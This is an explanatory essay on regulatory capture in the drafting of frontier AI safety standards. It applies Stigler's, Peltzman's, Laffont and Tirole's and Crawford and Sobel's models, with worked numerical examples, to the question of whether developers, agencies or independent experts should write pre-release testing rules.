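# Regulatory capture and expert knowledge in the drafting of AI safety standards

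## What AI safety standards are and who can write them

An AI safety standard is a written specification of how a company must test, secure, document or restrict an AI model. Some standards are voluntary and others carry the force of law. The most contested ones apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These companies know more about their models than any government does, but they also stand to make or lose money depending on what the standards require. This is why people argue about who should write the standards.

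In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Later that month The Information reported that the three companies meant to go ahead without government oversight (*Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*). The body would reportedly set standards for testing models before release (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026), so the three developers would be setting the tests for their own models.

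Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, had already argued for a similar body, though one with a federal overseer, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Under his plan, industry would provide most of the money, because good technical staff and large-scale testing are expensive, and the first tests would be designed in consultation with developers. The Tribune's opinion article *Is Amodei's call for an AI pause self-serving*, which discusses that plan and a related one from Anthropic's chief executive, objects that companies should not be the only ones deciding how much risk society accepts from products they profit from. The title of Constantin's *Nick Clegg says AI labs can't keep marking their own homework* (2026) reports much the same complaint from Clegg, a former Meta executive.

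Because AI companies built the models, defenders of their role in writing safety standards infer that they know what to test, while critics infer that they would gain from an easy test. Both inferences can be right. The Financial Express opinion piece *Question mark over AI giants' audits* accepts that the companies have expertise but warns readers not to assume that it offsets their commercial interest.

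According to the information argument, developers must help write the rules because they have technical knowledge that regulators lack. Public choice theory assumes that officials, voters and firms pursue their own interests much as buyers and sellers do. It predicts that firms will bend such rules to their own advantage, a prediction most economists associate with George Stigler.

### What a standard contains

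Suppose a standard requires developers to test, before they release a model, whether it would help someone carry out a cyberattack. That general duty is easy to agree to, but nobody can apply it until a drafter decides which tasks the model must attempt, what score counts as failure and what happens to a model that fails. The drafter might choose fifty break-in exercises against simulated company networks, fail any model that completes more than five, and bar developers from releasing a failing model to the general public.

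Choosing the exercises takes technical knowledge of which simulated break-ins resemble real ones and whether the solutions were in the model's training data. It also requires a judgment about which dangers matter most, because exercises that test whether a model would help a novice attack a school may show very little about whether it would help a skilled group attack a power grid.

The threshold is harder still. Engineers can roughly estimate how a score on simulated networks relates to attacks on real ones, though they disagree a lot about it. But a developer's staff have no special claim to decide how many extra attacks a society should accept in return for a model that also helps defenders, because that isn't an engineering question. Much the same is true of the consequence of failure. Whether to forbid release or allow it with safeguards depends partly on how well the safeguards hold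 up against people trying to get round them, but also on who should bear the burden of a delay or a mistake.

Seemingly minor details, such as the number of attempts allowed, can matter more than the pass threshold. A model with a 5% chance of completing any given exercise on a single attempt would complete two or three of the fifty on average if it had one attempt at each, and would very probably pass. With ten independent attempts at each, its chance per exercise rises to about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰), so it would complete around twenty and fail badly. Real attackers can usually try more than once. A drafter who wanted a lenient test could leave the one-tenth threshold alone and write "one attempt" into an annex, and a reader with no experience of such tests might well miss it.

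Real proposals leave the same details unspecified. Under Hassabis's plan, the standards body would choose the benchmarks and scores that make a model "Frontier-class". Developers would share such models for review up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. Later, a model would have to pass before its developer could deploy it in the United States. Even the 30-day figure reflects both an estimate of how long good testing takes and a decision about how much delay is tolerable.

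### Statute, standard, audit and enforcement

People often confuse statutes, standards, audits and enforcement when they argue about AI rules, but different people can control each one. A statute creates a legal duty, and a standard specifies what satisfies that duty. An audit checks whether a particular developer has met the standard. Enforcement is what happens if the developer has not, such as a fine or an order to withdraw the model.

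The plan the Australian government announced on 10 November 2026 has all of these parts. According to *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Piper Alderman (2026), the government intends to legislate mandatory protections through a set of AI Standards, and companies would have to keep up with the Standards as they change. Companies would also have to allow independent evaluation of their models, and a new regulator would impose penalties. The government has not published a draft bill or said which companies or models the law will cover.

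*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies separate gaps in British law: the definition of acceptable risk, statutory powers to gain access to models, independent verification of safety claims and a power to stop. In the United States, requirements vary by state. According to Tam's *United States*, California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and Illinois will add annual independent audits from 2028, while federal measures remain largely voluntary. A safety framework is a developer's own policy on which model capabilities trigger which tests and safeguards, so California's statute leaves each company to write much of the detail for itself.

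The separation between writing, auditing and enforcing a standard matters because a company that controls one of these may not need to control the others. If the standard is weak, even an honest auditor will report that the developer complies. If nobody can enforce a demanding standard, compliance is voluntary in practice.

Voluntary advice can later become binding, though. Britain's AI Security Institute, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), says it does not want to mandate requirements but hopes to work with developers on best practice that could later inform formal standards. Hassabis's scheme would also begin as a voluntary review. The people who settle the wording at that stage, when it seems to matter little, may end up having written binding rules.

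### The possible drafters

The drafter is whoever writes the text, as distinct from those who comment on it and those who approve it. Ministers and legislators approve a good deal of technical text that they could not have written. For AI safety standards the candidates are these:

- A legislature can put the details into the statute itself. It answers to voters, but it amends laws slowly, and few of its members can judge a test protocol.
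- A government agency can write the details, either as binding rules under powers that the legislature grants or, like the AI Security Institute, as guidance.
- Independent experts can hold the pen on a public authority's behalf. The European Union used independent chairs for its code of practice for general-purpose AI models.
- A standards committee can negotiate the text among its members, who commonly include company employees. The EU's AI Act relies on committees of this kind for its technical standards.
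- Each developer can write its own standard, as in California. Aviation has a related arrangement, in which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX.
- Private verifiers, outside bodies that a state approves to check developers, can also write the criteria they check against.
- An industry body can write one standard for all its members. The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American brokerage firms. It is private and industry-funded, but the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it, as Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) explains.

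The heads of the leading developers disagree about what kind of body should oversee AI. In July 2026, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency like the FAA that could block releases from its first day. Hassabis wanted something like FINRA. Sam Altman of OpenAI preferred an American-led international forum modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which would certify countries as well as companies. These designs differ more over who makes the final decision than over where the technical knowledge would come from, and any of the three might end up relying on drafts by the companies' own engineers.

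### Capture and information asymmetry

Information asymmetry exists when one side of a dealing has relevant information that the other cannot easily find out. An AI developer knows how its model behaved in unpublished tests and how hard its staff tried to make the model misbehave. A regulator without the power to demand this information has to rely on what the developer chooses to show.

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry's efforts consistently or repeatedly shift rules, or their enforcement, away from the public interest and towards the industry's. This follows a definition by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss, which Wallach quotes in *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a sceptical review of their book. Under this definition, a rule that companies like is not captured if it also serves the public. Nor is a bad rule that officials wrote by mistake,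 or one that an elected government chose because it openly favours business.

The definition of regulatory capture does not require bribery or bad faith. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a centralised government regulator for AI, accepts that the process need not be corrupt. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, a critic of the large developers, told Tom's Hardware in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that many of the industry's views on safety are "very genuinely held", though he thinks commercial considerations are a major factor.

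Capture is harder to prove than to define. Wallach points out that the definition requires an accuser to say what the public interest is, and that the two editors concede in a footnote that probably no single case meets it without controversy. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, give an example of how easily people assume capture without proving it. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, wrote to a railroad president advising him not to seek the repeal of the law that had created a federal railroad commission, because the commission would come to share the railroads' views. Scholars and senators have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that the commission was captive, but it shows only that one man with a stake in the matter expected it to be. Moss and Carpenter also argue that capture comes in degrees, so the useful question about a standard is how far,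 and on which points, the industry moved it.

Regulatory capture can make rules too weak or too strict. For *How Do AI Companies Fine-Tune Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on AI policy, who worried mainly that industry influence would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that over-emphasised some goals at the expense of others. Experts named agenda-setting as a channel of influence in 15 of the 17 interviews, and the management of information in nine. Industry influence could also produce rules so demanding that only the largest firms can meet them. Axios observed that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams for a complex certification process, which startups and open-source developers mostly lack. When Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers could coordinate on safety, Federal Trade Commission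 chairman Andrew Ferguson warned that such requests could look like "moat digging" (Fladgate, *AI Round-Up*, 2026).

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* disputes the second worry. It argues that technology companies have seldom lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades, and that a central AI regulator would be at greater risk from other groups whose incomes AI threatens, such as lawyers, media companies and the healthcare industry. This is a reason to watch more than one lobby, but it does much less to settle how frontier developers would use power over standards, since technology companies have rarely held such power.

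Frontier AI makes both problems worse than they are in most industries. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists fast innovation, information asymmetry and concentrated resources as the conditions that favour capture, and AI has all three. Only a few firms work at the frontier, so a regulator who doubts one developer's account has hardly anyone else to ask. Developers keep their models secret, and the Commons committee counts the lack of statutory powers of access among Britain's regulatory gaps. AI changes so quickly that Hassabis would update the tests perhaps every quarter, and the regulator may need the developers' help to draft each update. Qualified staff are also scarce. Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society, which would take time even if the money were available.

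### Four questions for comparing drafters

An aircraft maker, a European committee and a state-approved auditor have little in common on the surface. Four questions make it possible to compare them:

1. Who drafted the text?
2. What knowledge did the industry supply?
3. What changed in the text, and in whose favour?
4. What check remained outside the industry?

Who supplied the knowledge in a standard is a separate question from who wrote it, because the name on a document shows little about where its contents came from. The public record may not show much more. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 American federal dockets (proposed rules and requests for information) concerning AI. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society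 groups cited significantly more research and law. The paper concludes that there is little support for the idea that companies can capture regulators through the amount of information they supply in comments alone. This is some evidence against the simplest account of capture, but the study counts citations, and what only a frontier developer knows is largely unpublished. Such knowledge is more likely to reach a drafter in a meeting or a joint testing exercise, where no citation would record it.

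Changes in the text are the best evidence available, but they are ambiguous. In the hypothetical cyberattack test, a developer might persuade the drafter to cut the number of attempts from ten to one. The reason could be that ten attempts are expensive and add little, or that the developer's next model would fail. Wallach makes this objection to a study of American transport rules that inferred capture from consistent business influence. The study's data could not distinguish capture from "business winning arguments legitimately". The reasons for an edit therefore matter as well as the edit itself, and it helps to know whether anyone without a stake in the result examined those reasons.

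An outside check on the industry is someone who does not depend on the developers and can test a model, or reject or change a proposed standard. The Securities and Exchange Commission has that role over FINRA. Hassabis wants his standards body to eventually build its own tests that developers have not seen, which would make it less reliant on them for knowledge, though not for money. Financial Express argues that evaluators should control their own technical conclusions, with companies free to correct errors and point out security risks, because an evaluator is a weak check on a company that can stop it from publishing damaging findings.

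## The public choice account of how industries shape their own rules

The public choice account of capture starts with how much a rule is worth to each person it affects, an idea the economist Mancur Olson developed in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965).

### Concentrated gains and scattered costs

Suppose a rule costs 100 million users of AI models $2 each and gives four developers $50 million each. The two sides have the same amount at stake, $200 million. But a user who spent half an hour reading about the rule would give up more than $2 worth of time, so most users sensibly never find out about it. Economists call this rational ignorance. Each developer can pay lawyers to study every line of the draft and still keep most of its $50 million.

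Even users who knew about the rule would find it hard to act together. If a campaign to defeat the rule cost $10 million, ten cents from each user would pay for it and save each of them $2. But a user who contributes nothing also saves $2 if the campaign succeeds, and one person's ten cents won't decide whether it does. Developers have this free-rider problem too, but it is much milder. If securing the rule took $10 million of lobbying, a single developer could pay for all of it and still gain $40 million, and four companies could easily agree to split the cost.

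This can happen even when users lose more than developers gain. If the rule cost each user $3, users would lose $300 million while developers gained $200 million, but hardly anyone would read the draft because of the extra dollar. Rules that do more harm than good can therefore survive if the harm is spread across enough people.

But scattered interests sometimes win. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, give the example of Superfund, the American program for cleaning up toxic waste. Congress passed it in 1980 over the chemical industry's vehement objections, after the national press had covered the contamination at Love Canal. News coverage gives voters information they would never have gathered themselves. AI safety is an awkward case for Olson's argument because the public's stake is more like a small chance of a very large loss than $2 a head. People may ignore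 such a risk for years, then care about it a great deal after an accident.

### What industries want and what politicians need

Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) treated regulation as a product with a demand and a supply. Its central claim was that, as a rule, regulation is "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit.

On the demand side, an industry wants the state's power to compel people, which no company has. It can use that power to obtain a cash subsidy, keep out new competitors, hamper substitutes for its product or fix prices. A cash subsidy would draw new firms into the industry to share it. Stigler's example was the American quota on oil imports, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year. He reckoned that the industry would have found $2.5 billion in cash equally attractive if refiners had not had to share it with newcomers. He therefore expected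 any industry with enough political power to seek control over entry. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk line since its creation in 1938.

AI safety standards could provide two of these four benefits. A requirement to pass a test before release controls entry. Strict conditions on publishing a model's weights (the trained parameters, which anyone could then download and run) would restrict a substitute for the access the largest developers sell.

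On the supply side, political parties need votes and resources. Citizens cannot vote on each rule, so they elect representatives who decide hundreds of questions. A representative who refuses favours to ten large industries makes ten well-funded enemies, while the voters who benefit barely notice. An industry can repay a helpful politician without a bribe, such as by contributing to a campaign or sending business to the politician's law firm.

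Stigler also noticed that politics changes how an industry divides the gains. When the government allocated oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily oil input and the largest only 3.8%. Small firms have votes and sympathetic representatives, so capture doesn't always favour the biggest companies. But Stigler was describing industries with many firms, and frontier AI has only a few.

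Stigler's statistical evidence was weaker than his argument. In the early 1930s, the American states limited the weight of trucks, which competed with railroads mainly over short distances. Stigler found that states with shorter average rail hauls had stricter limits, as expected if railroads had influenced the rules. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, report an alternative explanation from the political scientist Daniel Carpenter. Sparsely populated states tend to have longer rail hauls, and heavy trucks endanger fewer people there, so a legislature that cared only about safety might have set the same limits.

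Stigler notes in his paper that Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railroad station but only 7,000 if it served two or more and therefore competed with the railroad. Safety doesn't explain the difference, because stopping at a second station doesn't make a truck more dangerous to the public. For AI standards too, a clause that makes no sense on safety grounds would be better evidence of capture than a general correlation between rules and company interests.

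### Why an industry rarely gets everything

Sam Peltzman, a colleague of Stigler's, turned the theory into a mathematical model in 1976. In it, a regulator sets a price *p* to maximise political support, *M*(*p*, π), where π is the industry's profit. Support falls as the price rises, because consumers resent paying more, but rises with profit, because a profitable industry can reward the regulator. Profit increases with the price up to the price a monopolist would charge.

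At the price that wins the regulator the most support, a small increase would lose as much support from consumers as it would gain from the industry. In symbols, *M*ₚ + *M*_π · π′(*p*) = 0, where *M*ₚ is the effect of price on support, *M*_π is the effect of profit on support and π′(*p*) is the extra profit from a slightly higher price. Since *M*ₚ is negative and *M*_π is positive, π′(*p*) must be positive. Profit peaks at the monopoly price, where π′(*p*) is zero, so the regulator sets a lower price.

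Suppose a product costs $20 to make, and consumers buy 100 − *p* units at price *p*. Competition would push the price down to $20, leaving no profit, while a monopolist would charge $60 and earn $1,600. Suppose also that the regulator gains one point of political support for each dollar of industry profit and loses 40 points for each dollar added to the price. The regulator's support is highest at a price of $40, between the competitive and monopoly prices, where the industry earns $1,200.

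Cutting the price from $60 to $59 would cost the industry only $1 of profit but please every customer, so the regulator has no reason to allow the full monopoly price. Raising the price from $20 to $21 would create $79 of profit, which is worth more to the regulator than the 40 units of consumer support it would lose. Consumers would have to care twice as much to keep the price at $20.

One could apply this model to a safety standard by replacing the price with the amount of risk the standard leaves to the public. The model then suggests that a regulator who wants support will weaken a test somewhat but seldom abolish it. The analogy is loose, because consumers notice prices whenever they buy something but may never notice a risk.

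Peltzman later pointed out a gap in Stigler's theory, writing in an essay for Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, in *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, that industries often, and perhaps mainly, resist new regulation. He thinks the theory better explains what happens after a regulator exists, when the industry learns to work with it. Peltzman also saw how much circumstances can matter. In 1971 he was on a White House committee that wanted to deregulate freight transport. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House, blocked the plan because truckers and their union had members in most congressional districts. As president, Ford made the same reform a top priority, and within five years it had become law. By then inflation had made falling prices politically valuable, and propping up bankrupt railroads was costing the government billions of dollars.

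### What an agency can keep quiet

Carrigan and Coglianese criticise Stigler for making little distinction between legislators and officials at regulatory agencies. The difference matters because agencies usually know more than the legislators who instruct them. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole modelled this in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), using a legislature, an agency and a firm. The firm knows its own costs. The agency sometimes finds proof of them, which it can hide but cannot forge.

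Suppose the legislature has to offer a fixed payment for a piece of work. An efficient firm could do the work for $20 million and an inefficient one for $60 million, but only the firm knows which it is. To be sure of getting the work done, the legislature must offer $60 million, which leaves an efficient firm with a $40 million profit. If the agency can prove that the firm is efficient, the legislature can offer $20 million instead, so the firm gains $40 million when the agency withholds that proof.

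The firm can't hand this money directly to officials. It has to reward them indirectly, such as by promising them jobs, and some of the value is lost. If each dollar the firm spends is worth 25 cents to the officials, its largest possible offer is worth $10 million to them.

The legislature has two remedies. It can reward the agency for disclosure by more than $10 million, in money or in something officials value as much, or it can reduce what the firm gains from secrecy. For example, it could pay the firm $30 million plus half of its actual costs. An inefficient firm would receive $60 million and break even, while an efficient one would receive $40 million and keep $20 million after costs, so silence would be worth half as much as before. But the firm would keep only half of every dollar it saved, which would give it less reason to work efficiently.

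A government body that tests AI models is more likely to conceal a test result than a cost. If failing a test would block a release worth $500 million, the developer would gain up to that much from the tester's silence. A legislature could reward testers for publishing failures. It could also let a failed model go on sale with extra safeguards, which would make concealment less valuable but would give developers less reason to build models that pass.

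Laffont and David Martimort later argued that splitting oversight among several regulators also makes collusion harder, because each has less information to hide. Moss and Carpenter doubt that this would help in very complex industries, where splitting scarce expertise could leave every regulator more dependent on the companies.

### Compliance costs and smaller rivals

A rule can help the largest firms in an industry even though it costs them money. Suppose every AI developer earns a profit of 15% of revenue, and a new standard then requires each one to run tests, hire an auditor and keep records, at a cost of $20 million a year regardless of size.

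| | Incumbent | Entrant |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $20 billion | $100 million |
| Compliance cost as a share of revenue | 0.1% | 20% |
| Profit before the rule | $3 billion | $15 million |
| Profit after the rule | $2.98 billion | loss of $5 million |

If two such entrants close and their customers move to the incumbent, it gains $200 million of revenue and about $30 million of profit, which is more than the standard costs it. Lancieri and Zingales mention a real example, Hewlett-Packard, which pushed for stricter environmental controls to raise its rivals' costs.

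Open-weight developers, which publish their models' weights, would often have a harder time than other entrants. Many of them earn little from each user, so they have less revenue to cover a fixed cost. They couldn't meet some duties however much they spent, because they can't monitor people who run a model on their own computers or withdraw a model that people have already copied. A drafter who was thinking only of models that companies run on their own servers might write a standard that excluded open-weight rivals without mentioning them.

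But there is a safety argument for the same duties. If a model could help someone attack a power grid, the fact that nobody can withdraw it matters a lot, regardless of the size of the company that made it. Harm to rivals therefore isn't enough to show whether a standard is captured. A more informative question is whether a cheaper standard would protect the public equally well. A drafter could exempt models well below the frontier, or the government could pay for small developers' tests. If an incumbent fought changes like these without giving a safety reason, a desire for fewer rivals would become the more plausible explanation of its support for the standard.

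Rules of this kind can attract support from people with nothing to gain financially. The economist Bruce Yandle explained this in 1983 with the example of laws that close liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support such laws on religious grounds, while bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, support them because they get a day without legal competition. Even if the two groups never meet, both have an interest in making sure that the stores really close, and politicians can give the public the Baptists' reasons while accepting the bootleggers' money.

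AI safety campaigners and large developers could form a similar coalition in favour of testing before release. Yandle's story doesn't imply that the Baptists are wrong, and some of a developer's own staff may sincerely hold the campaigners' views. But it does suggest watching the details of the rules, where the two groups' interests differ. A developer looking for protection would care mainly about which companies have to take the test, rather than how hard it is, which would be the campaigners' main concern.

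### Influence without a bargain

The argument so far assumes that officials calculate what they will gain. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, Kwak (2014) argues that an industry can also lead regulators to adopt its views. A regulator might then serve the industry while sincerely trying to serve the public. Kwak calls this cultural capture and says it can arise because regulators tend to trust people they see as members of their own group, people of higher status and people in their social circle.

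He draws on psychological experiments for the first two. In one, Swiss officer trainees trusted members of their own platoon more than others, even though the army had assigned them to platoons at random. In another, researchers awarded some participants a "star", supposedly for doing well in a trivia quiz but in effect at random. Other people then offered those participants more money in a bargaining game.

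Kwak thinks similar loyalties affected American financial regulators before the crisis that began in 2007. People often worked as both officials and bankers during their careers. Between 2009 and mid-2010, 148 former employees of the financial regulators registered as lobbyists. Kwak also describes a 2010 visit to a large bank by a team setting up a new consumer protection agency. A bank executive introduced himself to a man he took for one of the visitors. The man told him "I'm one of you", although he worked for the bank's regulator.

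The experiments show that these biases exist, but not how much of financial policy they explain. Kwak concedes that it will usually be impossible to prove that cultural capture decided an outcome, because people have several reasons for what they believe. Conditions in AI would encourage cultural capture, because few people can judge a model test, and a government that wants to hire them often has to recruit them from the developers or compete with the developers for them.

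Kwak's remedies include consulting outside academics, recruiting regulators from more varied backgrounds, and appointing official devil's advocates within agencies. But Moss and Carpenter note that the economist Luigi Zingales has asked whether academics are open to capture too.

The legal scholar Wendy Wagner described a different route, information capture, in 2010. American agencies must consider everything that people submit about a proposed rule, and an industry can exploit this duty by overwhelming officials with complex technical material. The comments on AI rules that Tran and colleagues examined don't fit this description very well, since businesses cited less evidence than other commenters. However, a company can overwhelm an agency with technical detail without citing anything.

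### What would prove capture

Carpenter and Moss propose a three-part test. Anyone who alleges capture should:

1. give an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could show to be wrong;
2. show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's;
3. show that the industry intended this and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

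If the drafter of the cyberattack test cut the number of attempts from ten to one, a critic would first have to argue that ten attempts serve the public better. The critic could show the change by comparing the two drafts, but would also need evidence that developers pushed for it knowing that it weakened the test, such as a submission in which they requested it and an internal message in which they explained why. The internal message would be the hardest to obtain.

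The first step, identifying the public interest, is also difficult. Writing in ProMarket, Carpenter suggests defining it by statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld if challenged. Capture would then mean policy that served an industry at the expense of the statute's purpose. This works for established fields such as drug approval, but many AI safety standards are voluntary, so there is often no statute to compare them with.

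Very few cases pass the whole test. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board's control of airline entry comes closest in the United States, but they call the proof elusive even there. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the band of frequencies for broadcasting. David Moss and Jonathan Decker found no evidence that broadcasters had improperly influenced this decision, although later writers treated it as a classic case of capture that favoured existing stations. Every major interest group, including listeners, had supported the refusal.

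Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard may miss some real cases. I expect it to miss quite a few in AI, where companies keep their test results and internal discussions private. Failure to prove capture under these conditions is only weak evidence that none took place.

Moss and Carpenter also distinguish between weak and strong capture. A weakly captured rule still does more good than harm, while a strongly captured one leaves the public worse off than having no rule. Suppose a standard brings benefits worth $100 million and costs $60 million. If industry influence destroys $25 million of the benefits, the standard is still worth $15 million to the public. If it destroys $50 million, the standard does $10 million of net harm, and the public would gain from abolishing it. They suspect that strong capture is rare.

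Carrigan and Coglianese raise broader objections to Stigler. Industries have often fought costly rules and lost, as many did over environmental regulation. In the late 1970s and early 1980s the United States deregulated airlines, trucking, telecommunications and natural gas, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that incumbents use regulation to keep rivals out. Officials may care about their agency's mission as well as their careers. And Stigler assumed that private and public interests conflict, although a rule can sometimes serve both. These objections refute the claim that industry always wins, but Stigler wrote that large industries don't get everything they want. The objections are much weaker against the narrower prediction that a few firms with a lot at stake will influence a technical text more than millions of people who each have little at stake.

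### The evidence on AI policy

Research on capture in AI policy is still at an early stage, but the interviews by Wei and colleagues help show where influence might occur. Agenda-setting came up most often. Experts also named advocacy in 13 of the 17 interviews, the capture of academics in ten and cultural capture through status in seven. These figures don't measure how often each channel changed a rule, and 17 people are too few to represent everyone who works on AI policy.

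Agenda-setting is a prominent form of influence, and researchers who study standards by comparing drafts can miss it. If developers persuade a government to write a standard about cyberattacks and leave out, say, the effects of AI on employment, the first draft will already reflect their influence, even if nothing changes between that draft and the last one.

Birhane and colleagues (2026) instead drew 27 mechanisms of capture from 100 news articles. News reports can provide dates, names and documents that interviews lack. But journalists tend to cover conspicuous lobbying, such as a dinner with a minister, and are less likely to report an edit to a technical annex. A list of mechanisms also can't show how often each one succeeds. Neither study tries to show, for a particular AI standard, all three things that Carpenter and Moss require.

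### Weaker rules or higher barriers

Critics of industry influence on AI rules often have opposite dangers in mind. Stigler worried mainly about barriers to entry. Carpenter and Moss call the other danger corrosive capture, in which companies make rules or enforcement weaker than the public interest requires. They think it is probably now the more common danger, partly because many modern rules concern health, safety and the environment, and firms usually want to loosen such rules. One method of corrosive capture is preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking agencies used it to free the banks they supervised from state mortgage laws.

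Most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed feared corrosive capture, which weakens regulation. *Law Proofing the Future* focuses more on barriers to entry and predicts that companies like Google and Facebook will shape the rules meant to constrain them. It proposes writing few new rules for AI and relying on general law, such as liability for fraud and for causing harm, which courts can apply to new technology case by case. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* puts less weight on the risk that technology companies will build new barriers, but notes that the large ones have often used existing regulations to their advantage.

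People who fear barriers to entry usually want fewer or simpler requirements, while people who fear weak rules want a regulator with more staff and stronger powers. Carpenter and Moss suggest replacing a rule that companies have weakened rather than removing it, because removal might give the companies what they wanted.

A single standard can do little for safety and still keep out new competitors. If the $20 million compliance process included a test that almost every model passes, the test would barely improve safety, but the cost would still push the entrant into a loss, and the incumbent could advertise its certificate. Making the test harder would fix the safety problem but leave the entrant with the same cost, while exempting small developers would remove that cost but leave the test too easy.

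## The argument that developers hold knowledge regulators need

The information argument applies even if developers don't act in the public interest. An honest official who knows little about AI models may write a worse standard than a self-interested engineer who knows a lot, because the official's mistakes could do more harm than the engineer's bias.

An outside drafter of the cyberattack test might miss much of what a developer's staff know: how far a model's score rises when skilled people spend a week improving its tools, which exercises resemble its training data, and which safeguards the company's own testers have already broken. Companies publish only some of this, and some of it isn't written down anywhere. A government can demand documents by law, but an official has to suspect a problem before asking about it. Without this knowledge, a drafter could write a test that is too easy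 and lets a dangerous model through, or one that is too hard and may keep a useful model from the people who defend computer networks.

*The Benefits of Capture* (Reiss, 2012), a legal article defending close ties between regulators and industry, adds that companies have more reason to share information with a friendly regulator than with a hostile one. Companies can also warn officials about unintended consequences, and voluntary compliance costs less than enforcement.

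Critics can accept all of this and still object that the developer's bias will harm the public more than its knowledge will help. Whether they are right depends on how large the bias is relative to the regulator's ignorance, and economists have a simple model for comparing the two.

### A model of knowledge and bias

Suppose the laxity of a rule is measured on a scale from 0, the strictest rule that could ever be right for the public, to 1, the laxest that could be right. The right level in a particular case, θ (theta), depends on facts that only the developer knows, such as how dangerous the model is and how well its safeguards work. The regulator knows only that θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

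The developer also wants the rule to fit the facts, but it always prefers a rule laxer than the right one by an amount *b*, the developer bias. If θ is 0.4 and *b* is 0.1, the developer wants a rule of 0.5. The public's loss is the square of the distance between the actual rule and θ, so an error twice as large is four times as bad.

A regulator who has to guess does best by choosing 0.5, the middle of the range. This guess can be wrong by as much as 0.5, and its average squared error is 1/12, or about 0.083.

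### Asking the developer

If the regulator asked the developer what θ is and then wrote the rule itself, it could not trust any exact figure, because the developer would always have a reason to overstate it. If the regulator believed the answer, a developer who knew that θ was 0.4 would say 0.5. If the regulator learned to subtract 0.1 from every answer, the developer would say 0.6.

Vaguer statements can be credible. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that when an expert and a decision-maker each respond sensibly to the other, the expert in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Economists call this cheap talk, because any statement is equally easy to make and nobody can check it.

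When *b* is 0.1, there are two ranges, divided at 0.3. The regulator sets the rule at the midpoint of the range the developer reports, which is 0.15 for the lower range and 0.65 for the upper. If θ is exactly 0.3, the developer wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both rules, so it has no preference between them. It prefers the stricter rule if θ is lower and the laxer one if θ is higher, so it has no reason to lie about which range θ is in. The average loss is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031, which is much lower than the loss from guessing.

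The developer can't credibly use three ranges. Each range has to be wider than the one below it by 4*b*, which is 0.4 here, to stop the developer from claiming to be in the next range up. Three ranges would have to cover more than 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, but the scale is only 1 long. Once *b* reaches 0.25, even two ranges don't fit, so the regulator learns nothing from consultation.

The lower range is also much narrower than the upper one, so the regulator learns more from a developer that concedes the need for a strict rule than from one that asks for a lax rule. This is as one would expect when a lax rule serves all the developer's interests.

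### Letting the developer write the rule

Economists use "delegation" to mean giving a decision to the better-informed party. *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals* (2025) traces the subject to a question Bengt Holmström posed in the 1970s, which it restates as how much discretion to give someone who knows more but may be biased.

If the developer has complete discretion, it sets the rule at θ + *b*. The rule is then always too lax by 0.1, and the loss is *b*², or 0.01, which is less than a third of the loss from consultation. The bias is the only source of loss because the developer uses everything it knows.

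The regulator can do a little better by setting a legal cap on laxness and letting the developer choose any rule up to the cap. The best cap is 1 − *b*, or 0.9. It makes no difference when θ is below 0.8, because the developer wants less than 0.9. When θ is 0.9, the developer wants 1.0 but must accept 0.9, which is exactly right. When θ is 1, the cap makes the rule too strict by 0.1, but without the cap it would be too lax by the same amount. The average loss falls to *b*² − 4*b*³/3, or about 0.0087.

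These are the average losses for three sizes of bias:

| | *b* = 0.1 | *b* = 0.2 | *b* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator guesses | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Regulator consults the developer, then decides | 0.031 | 0.061 | 0.083 |
| Developer decides freely | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.090 |
| Developer decides, with a cap at 1 − *b* | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.054 |

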